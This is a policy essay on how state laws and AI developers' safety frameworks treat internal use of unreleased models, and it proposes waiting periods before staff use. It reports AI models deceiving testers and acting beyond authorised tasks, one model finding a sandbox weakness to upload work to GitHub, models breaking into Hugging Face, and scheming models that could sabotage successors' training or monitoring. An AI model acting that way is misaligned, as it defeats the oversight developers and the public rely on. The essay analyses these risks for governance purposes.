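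The main problem with this reading is that a developer may employ its researchers through several subsidiaries. If each subsidiary were a third party, ordinary staff use would become deployment, and the clauses on internal use would cover much less. A court would more likely look at what the affiliate does with the model. Engineers at a subsidiary who work on the developer's projects look like internal users. A sister company with its own business, as Isomorphic Labs is to Google DeepMind, looks more like a third party. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which include public transparency, so they might require a developer to publish a report in a close case.

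#### Contractors

Many contractors fall within the exception for development and evaluation, whether or not they are third parties. A firm that rates a model's answers for training is helping to develop it, and one that looks for weaknesses is evaluating it. A contractor who uses an unreleased model for the developer's ordinary business, such as answering customer emails, is harder to classify because the contractor is legally separate from the developer but uses the model on its behalf.

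It seems more sensible to treat a contractor's use of the model for the developer's work as internal use, because the developer still decides what the model is for and benefits from the work. If the contractor could also use the model for other clients, the developer would have made it available to an outside business in the ordinary sense. The statutes do not set out this test and offer little other guidance. The Assembly committee notes that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, but that shows only that they distinguished contractors from employees for a different purpose.

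#### Cloud partners

Developers often run their models on another company's servers. The cloud company holds a copy of the weights, and the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying. On a very literal reading, a developer would therefore deploy its model by running it in a rented data centre, even if only its own staff used it. The exception for development would cover training on those servers, but not everyday staff use.

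A court would probably reject that reading. The cloud company stores and copies the weights only to carry out the developer's instructions, and the developer has not made the model available for the cloud company's own purposes. But the cloud company is a third party with the right to use the model if the contract lets it use the model in its own products or sell access to its customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models through Bedrock. Deployment could therefore happen when the cloud company's engineers get access to build the product, before any of its customers do.

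#### Government customers

A government agency that uses a model for its own work is a third party in the ordinary sense. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, but that definition limits who can be a developer, not who can be a third party. A developer that supplies an unreleased model to an intelligence agency for translation has deployed the model, even if the public never sees it.

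Under SB 53, a developer's contract with a federal body takes priority over any duty in the act that "strictly conflicts" with it. If the contract forbids the developer to reveal that the model exists, the developer does not have to publish a report on it. A contract that keeps only some technical details secret would not remove that duty, because the developer could publish a report with those details redacted. The exception does not cover contracts with state agencies or foreign governments.

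The amended New York act and the engrossed Illinois bill have no matching clause for federal contracts. Both let developers redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law, but even a redacted report reveals that the model exists. A developer with a secret federal contract would have to argue that federal law overrides the state requirement to publish.

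## Deployment in developers' own safety frameworks

US state laws largely let big developers decide when staff use of a new model calls for a safety review, and developers set out those decisions in their frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks seldom define the word "deployment" on its own. They usually add a word such as "public", "external" or "internal" and attach different checks to each kind. A powerful model generally has to pass its checks before release, while the checks on internal use cover fewer models and sometimes come after staff have started using them.

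### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, distinguishes "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models but defines neither phrase. A chatbot open to anyone is clearly public and a coding agent that only employees can use is internal, but a model offered to a few selected customers fits neither description well.

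The policy's main requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must cover other internal models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, either by automating research or through misalignment in high-stakes settings (where a model with access to sensitive systems acts against its developer's intentions).

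The ability to help with biological weapons therefore doesn't qualify an internal model for inclusion in a Risk Report. This is reasonable if the main worry is misuse by customers, who can't access the model, but less so if a thief or a malicious employee might use it. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry treat both as threats.

Anthropic must also sometimes publish an analysis of a single model between reports. It must do so when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds, regardless of when staff began using it. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made its determination on 20 March, the analysis would be due by 19 April, seven weeks after first use.

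The policy thus requires Anthropic to explain its internal use of a model but does not set a test that the model must pass before that use. In practice, Anthropic does have such a check, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this "pre-internal-deployment review process". Anthropic can change the review more easily because it comes from a report and not from the policy. However, Anthropic has promised to keep to the safeguards that its Risk Reports describe or to disclose noteworthy departures, usually in the next report.

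In the August report, Anthropic also makes a strong case for checking internal use carefully, arguing that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. The policy suggests that this is because a model a developer relies on heavily may have the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

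Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

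### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) refers to "external deployment" and "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was still classifying models under the framework in September 2026. The framework tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

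At the High level, all three areas require security controls, such as protection of the weights. A model with High ability in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Cybersecurity is the only area where OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get around sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

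In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could have that effect without any outside customers, yet reaching the level does not in itself require misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a "potential response" if the model can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

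At the Critical level, the difference between internal and external use matters much less, because OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. It must also halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

"Large-scale" leaves room for judgement, as does California's "extensively". Presumably a trial by 20 engineers is too small and daily use by the whole engineering staff counts.

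A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. As OpenAI explained when it introduced version 2 of the framework, the group then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team of specialist staff who supported this process. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

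### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta does define internal deployment. Pistillo quotes version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, from 2026, which applies the term to "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel". Like the definition by Stix and colleagues, this one depends on who has access, so it excludes staff use of public models. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid that gap because they cover all public models, and the August report discusses the risks from staff use of those models.

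Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous ability that call for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind at first reviewed these cases only before external launches, but version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its levels for advanced AI research. OpenAI also combines a level of ability with a scale of use, but it does so for hacking rather than AI research.

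### How internal use entered the frameworks

The earliest frameworks dealt with internal use mostly through limits on development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. A pause in development would have stopped a dangerous model before staff could use it, so a separate rule on internal use was less necessary.

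In October 2024, Anthropic treated internal use as a kind of deployment that needed lighter safeguards than public release. Under the stricter of its two safety standards at the time, a system open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to defeat its protections. When a system was deployed for internal use, for safety testing or to sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic instead required access controls and monitoring.

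The same version added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. This changed the reason for worrying about internal use, because a model can automate AI research without anyone outside the developer using it, whereas a model that helps amateurs make weapons is dangerous mainly when many people have access to it. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two, one for the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

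If a model crossed the lower threshold, the policy required Anthropic to set out the main risks from misalignment and show how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

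Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports and separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. The current threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If normal progress is a ninefold gain each year, from three times as much computation used three times as efficiently, the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

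Crossing this threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. It requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It can also lead to delays if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if those competitors all have strong safety measures. The policy therefore makes internal use more visible but weakens the commitment to pause.

OpenAI's changes were similarly mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and to consider releasing a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. But OpenAI also paid much more attention to misalignment during internal use in version 2. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its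 Preparedness Framework*, welcomed that change but found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. He also thought the framework was a weak commitment because it did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company began applying its checks earlier than version 2 required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. On 7 August, after determining that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This rule would cover a single engineer running Astra as an agent, whereas version 2's condition for internal use at the High level applies only to large-scale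 use.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards for three stages: containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. This is clearer than version 2 because internal deployment has its own tests instead of appearing as a condition for one area of ability.

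### OpenAI's separate document for regulators

OpenAI published a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's code of practice requires. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

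The two documents cover different risks and models. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But it covers only models that meet the legal definitions, including compute thresholds that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on.

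The legal document also uses "deployed" in two ways. OpenAI describes its scope as covering models deployed "externally, and in some cases internally", so internal use is a kind of deployment. Later it writes that a model with acceptable risks may be approved for "continued development and internal use" and may also "be deployed", which suggests that internal use is not deployment. The second sense is close to SB 53's definition, which covers only access for third parties.

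OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough. This commitment restricts use by OpenAI's own staff only if "deployment" includes internal use as well as release. The sentence about approving internal use suggests that OpenAI applies the same standard of acceptable risk to internal use and release, but the qualification "where applicable" makes this less certain.

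OpenAI's document is also narrower than SB 53 in one respect. The statute's framework duty extends to catastrophic risk from internal use in general, but the document covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. An employee using an unreleased model to design a weapon would be a different kind of internal risk. OpenAI could reply that its general definition of risk covers the development, storage and use of models, but its more specific statement about scope is hard to ignore.

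Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance frameworks. A promise in the policy is therefore not automatically one that California can enforce.

| | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
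|---|---|---|---|
| **Words used** | "Publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" | "External deployment" and "large-scale internal deployment" | "Deployed externally, and in some cases internally"; elsewhere, "deployed" seems to exclude internal use |
| **When internal use is covered** | When risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models; always for large-scale autonomous research | Large-scale use of a model with High hacking ability; any model at the Critical level | In some cases, for risks from getting around oversight |
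| **Due before internal use** | No published analysis; one is due within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at the High hacking level; safeguards during development at the Critical level | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable, "where applicable" |
| **Due before or at external release** | An analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Tests of dangerous abilities, and misuse safeguards at the High level in biology or hacking | Tests of dangerous abilities and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
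| **Who decides** | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and sometimes outside experts |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in tests (Reuters, 28 September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

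The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercial launch, but weaker evidence that the Preparedness Framework stopped this one. Version 2's specific conditions for external release mostly concern misuse by customers, while deception and unauthorised action are forms of misalignment, which version 2 connects with large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had already said in August that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may well have been one of these newer requirements. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

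Much less is known about internal use. OpenAI's testers ran the model, but it is unclear how many other employees used it, or whether they continued after the company shelved the release. Shelving a release does not in itself delete the model or end anyone's access to it. OpenAI might have kept the model to study what had gone wrong, trained it further or left it in limited use.

Some controls probably applied to any such use. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra because, it said, "Astra models" might have Critical hacking ability. The plural suggests that the rule was meant for the whole family, not just the first version.

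An earlier case shows that OpenAI can limit internal access separately from release. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which a limited number of staff were using by July. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured, so the company paused access. It built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

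If GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive for customers, there was at least as much reason to keep it from ordinary staff work, because an internal agent can often reach code, data and computing systems that a customer's agent can't. However, a company can watch a few hundred employees more closely than millions of users, and researchers need to run a faulty model to understand its faults. These points support supervised research on the model but do little to justify using it for everyday engineering.

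Under SB 53's definition, OpenAI did not deploy GPT-6.1 Astra unless it gave outsiders access for a purpose other than development or evaluation. Cancelling the release therefore removed the main reason OpenAI would have had to publish a report on the model.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause does not by itself stop staff from using a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a separate experiment on internal use, in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

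### Rules that companies write for themselves

The main objection to these frameworks is that each company writes, interprets and can replace the rules it has to follow. For example, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it let some training and evaluation of Astra continue under its new security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

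OpenAI may have kept to its framework, since the August finding was only that Astra might be Critical, and the new rules may have been the safeguards the framework called for. But the company itself decided when the threshold was met and which safeguards were enough, and an outsider would find it hard to show that either decision was wrong.

Companies can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up its research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall trend might simply continue. This reading of the risk is defensible, but it means that AI could do most of the work behind a company's progress without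 crossing the threshold.

The companies have serious reasons for wanting flexibility. Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. OpenAI cites the faster pace of releases as a reason for using tests that it can run quickly and often. A company can also tighten its own rules far faster than a legislature could. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had introduced stricter monitoring and security requirements and promised to update its framework, though it had not yet done so.

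Anthropic's argument about competition is more controversial. It no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone, arguing that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none is committed to stopping. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to match its competitors' safety measures when there is strong evidence that all of them are containing catastrophic risk, though Anthropic itself has to judge whether that evidence exists.

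Some procedures limit how freely Anthropic can act, though they only make a weaker rule visible and don't prevent the company from adopting one. Its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the date it takes effect, with a record of what changed. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures.

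SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow the frameworks they publish under the act. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that has promised to review internal use must therefore do so unless it removes the promise and discloses and justifies the change.

The law may also discourage companies from making precise promises. A developer that promises to review every model before any employee uses it can be penalised for missing one, so it faces much less risk if it promises to review internal use only "in some cases". Companies can sensibly respond by keeping a cautious legal document alongside a more ambitious voluntary one, but then the act does not cover the stronger commitments. Even the auditors that Illinois will require will compare each company's conduct with rules that the company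 wrote.

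## Use by the developer's own staff

Internal use ranges from an employee asking an unreleased model to tidy up an email to a group of agents running experiments for the next model, but laws and company frameworks usually refer to it as one activity. The risk depends on what the model is doing and how much of the company's code, data and computing power it can access.

### What staff use models for

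Pistillo gives human resources, legal and research departments as examples of where developers use their own models. This use can be permanent, or temporary before a release.

Office work, such as summarising meetings or drafting contracts, is the least worrying internal use, although it may give the model access to confidential documents. Coding is more worrying because a coding agent can change the software the company runs on. In 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, according to a press report cited by Stix and colleagues.

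Companies also use models for security and safety work. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* describes unreleased models writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. A model that does these jobs badly, or dishonestly, could weaken the controls meant to catch its mistakes. The article bases its claim that such use is largely unmonitored on a review of public materials, which are better evidence of what companies had disclosed than of what they were doing. OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring in August 2026.

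Using AI to research the next model causes the most concern. Anthropic says it uses Claude models to help develop future ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". Pistillo, who cites all three, summarises the worry that AI's abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them if it does more and more of the work of building its successors.

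Staff also differ in how much they leave to the model. One engineer might approve every change an agent proposes, while another lets it work overnight and reads a summary in the morning. Apollo Research says that internal systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones, and may also have permission to run commands and change critical infrastructure. Companies may also use a model in their ordinary work, a practice known as dogfooding, and discover what it can do before they have fully assessed it.

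### Three definitions of internal deployment

The definitions by Stix and colleagues, Acharya and Delaney, and Meta all depend on who has access to a model, and none refers to what staff do with it. They lead to the same classification for a model that only employees can use, but to different ones in less simple cases.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Acharya and Delaney | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
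| Only employees can use the model | Internal | Internal | Internal |
| A few outside experts can use it too | Not internal | Internal | Not internal |
| Staff use a public model with its safety filters switched off | Probably internal | Probably internal | Probably not internal |
| Staff use the same product as customers | Not internal | Not internal | Not internal |

The third case is difficult because Meta's definition of internal deployment refers to models, while the other two refer to systems. Safety filters outside the model are part of the system, so staff who work without them have a system that nobody else has, even though the model inside it is public. A company that used Meta's wording in its safety rules could therefore miss a more dangerous version of a product it had already released.

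The wording of a definition also affects whether it gives internal deployment a date. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as the act of making a system available inside the organisation, so it happens when the company opens access. Acharya and Delaney, and separately Meta, describe which models count as internal. A model could meet either description while it is still in training, before anyone has done any work with it. A duty that began "before internal deployment" would need a definition based on an act.

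### How long and how widely staff use unreleased models

Most of the public evidence comes from the developers. The six-month figure for GPT-4, for example, comes from OpenAI's system card. It measures how long the model was available, not how many employees used it or what they used it for.

More recent system cards describe internal use but don't give its duration. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dates staff use to late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before release. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions internal use of a "pre-final version". All three cards, which Pistillo quotes, suggest that work with a model can begin before its training ends. A regulator trying to date the start of internal use of Opus 4.6 could reasonably choose the first snapshot, the final one or some point during the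 gradual uptake between them.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. The delay can be longer for particular models. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) notes that, at the time of writing, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months.

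METR later charted the abilities of Anthropic's internal and public models. In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Brinton used the chart to compare the two day by day from late February to late September, and calculated an average gap of about 5 points on its capability index. The gap was 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn one of its public models, Claude Fable. A gap in points does not translate directly into months.

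The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This makes sense for measuring the effect on the whole company, but a small research team may start using the model weeks earlier, so the chart can understate how long the most consequential work goes on before release.

Evidence on the effects of internal use is harder to get. The best available evidence that it affects the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was published in November and drew on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR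 considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

### Published results from unreleased models

In 2026, developers began publishing important results from models that the public could not use. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

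Under California's definition, publishing a proof does not deploy the model that found it, because readers cannot use, modify or copy the model itself. The developer therefore does not have to publish a transparency report. In the EU, using the output might bring the system under the AI Act, but publishing the proof does not by itself place the model on the market.

Whether use by staff counts as deployment is less clear when outsiders choose the questions. Suppose a bank emails a problem to a developer, and an employee enters it into an unreleased model and sends back the answer. The bank receives only the model's answer, but so do the customers of an API, and an API clearly makes a model available. If the developer sold this service every day, a regulator would have a good argument that the bank was using the model and the employee was only a go-between. The argument is much weaker when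 a developer picks a famous problem itself and publishes a single result.

A model's published output can also be dangerous even when outsiders can't use the model. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), experts did not consider the attack a threat, and a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the US standards. If it had, anyone who understood the paper could have tried to use the attack.

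Publishing work made with a model is not a good trigger for assessing the model. Staff constantly put AI-written text and code into public documents and products, so the trigger would apply almost all the time. Reviewing a dangerous result before publishing it, as security researchers do with software flaws, would deal with the risk more directly.

Such results give outsiders some evidence about a model they cannot test. A proof shows that the model can do at least that well in mathematics, perhaps with help. But the company chooses which results to publish, and a proof does not show whether the model deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment.

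### The argument for assessing models before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) sets out the main case against waiting until release to assess a model. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers use their most capable models internally before outsiders can use them.
2. Some serious harms do not need an outside user.
3. An assessment at release comes too late to prevent those harms.

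If all three are true, a developer should assess a model before its staff start to rely on it.

The evidence on internal and public models supports the first premise, at least for now. Stix and colleagues expect the gap between these models to grow because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that can automate their work has a reason to keep its best model for itself, use it to extend its lead and tell competitors less about it. But competition for customers encourages earlier release. If a company released each model as soon as it was finished, there would be almost no gap, and its release assessment would come early enough to cover most staff use.

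The main examples of harms that can occur without outside users are theft, misuse by employees and misaligned behaviour by the model. Stix and colleagues concentrate on two longer-term dangers. One is that a company could unknowingly entrust its research to a model that is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other is that rapid AI progress inside one company could give it enormous power without the public or the government noticing.

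The security incidents of 2026 made this premise much easier to defend. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) say that the models involved had not been released to the public and that the harm occurred before any third party had access to them. They also cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments had gone wrong. The case of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that not all the models involved were unreleased, but the general point holds.

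The third premise is most convincing for work that affects later models. If an internal model adds a hidden flaw to its successor's training data, assessing the first model on the day of its release won't remove the flaw. The same applies if it has spent three months writing the software that monitors other models. The company may be able to reverse some of the damage if it has kept good logs and can check the work again. This is one reason *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls for companies to monitor internal use.

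However, an assessment before internal use also comes too late for some of these harms. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist. And the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, which is what such a rule would require, so the rule could increase the number of risky tests. The argument therefore supports a check before ordinary staff use, but duties to store models securely and test them safely need to begin earlier. METR's own recommendations include forecasting a model's abilities before training and paying more attention to security throughout development. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research.

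### Objections to counting internal use

A company's few thousand employees, whom it knows and can discipline, are less likely to include someone planning a biological attack than its hundreds of millions of customers. This is a good reason for lighter safeguards against misuse when a model is used internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, the possible answers included lighter requirements for internal than for external use, and identical requirements for both. OpenAI wrote its own answer instead, citing its rule for models at the Critical level.

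The risk from misalignment depends more on what a model can access than on how many people use it. A company can reasonably apply different safeguards to internal use, but it still has to find out what the model might do with its access.

A second worry is that assessments could slow research. Developers save many checkpoints, and fully assessing one could take longer than training the next. If staff had to wait for each assessment, a careful company might fall behind a careless one. Safety researchers would also lose access unless the rule exempted them.

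Regulators could limit the burden by covering only models substantially more capable than earlier ones, and staff could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Stix and colleagues add that industries working with dangerous organisms, new chemicals and new pesticides already assess risks and restrict internal access. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a pesticide, could help its developer build the next one within weeks. But it shows that governments sometimes regulate hazardous things before anyone sells them. Paperwork may be easier to reduce than delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a single standard for internal-use reports that would suit three regulatory frameworks.

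Companies also have reasons to keep internal use secret. If a company announces that its staff have started using a new model, competitors learn how far along the company is and spies learn what to look for. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that companies take these risks seriously. Confidential reporting would address much of them. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a system card before internal use and share it only with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The public would then have to trust those agencies to act on what they learn, and a leak from one of them could be worse than a leak from any single company.

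The hardest objection to answer is that testing and use overlap. For example, limited staff use of OpenAI's model for long tasks exposed failures that tests had missed. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to upload its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at that point. If the rules had banned all staff use until testing was complete, OpenAI might have found the problem later, when far more people were using the model.

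A ban based on purpose, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, works when a model is clearly being either tested or used. It is harder to apply to a supervised trial in which 20 engineers do real work and record every failure, because the trial is both. Regulators could treat such trials as testing if the developer limits the number of users, monitors everything the model does and keeps it away from critical systems. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could tell in advance whether it was within them.

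### Waiting periods before internal use

Several proposals would replace the judgement about when a model is safe enough with a fixed waiting period. They differ in what they hold back and in which event starts the waiting period.

The most detailed proposal is Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). For each checkpoint, a developer would compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) and file it with an auditor. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Wang suggests starting at 10 calendar days and perhaps rising to 90, since problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take longer to find.

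The hash fixes when the waiting period starts without revealing the model, and the auditor can later use it to check whether staff are using the model the developer filed. Suppose a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 8 March. With a 10-day wait, staff could start using the first on 11 March and the second on 18 March. Training could continue throughout, because Wang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. Blocking training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

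The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period. A developer could not easily avoid this by making many small improvements, since new checkpoints would be compared with that same model until another completed a waiting period. The rule would also exempt models below a minimum level of capability, to leave out harmless ones, and penalize developers that wrongly claimed a model was not covered. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

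Anthropic's 14-day experiment is narrower because it holds back only research into AI capabilities, so staff could presumably use a new model for safety research or office work from the first day. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives his proposed wait as 60 to 90 days after training.

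Restricting one kind of work targets the main danger, but the company must then classify the work. An engineer who uses the model to speed up a data centre may make the next training run faster without doing what the company calls capabilities research. The end of training is also a less precise starting point for the wait than the filing of a hash. The wait would achieve little if staff could use late snapshots for research before training ended, as they used snapshots of Opus 4.6 for other work.

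| Proposal | What it holds back | When the wait starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | When the developer files the hash | After 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Anthropic's experiment | Capabilities research | After training | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposal for legislation | AI research and development | After training | After 60 to 90 days |
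| An idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | AI research and development | After training | After nine months |
| Brinton | AI research and development | No set start | On public release |

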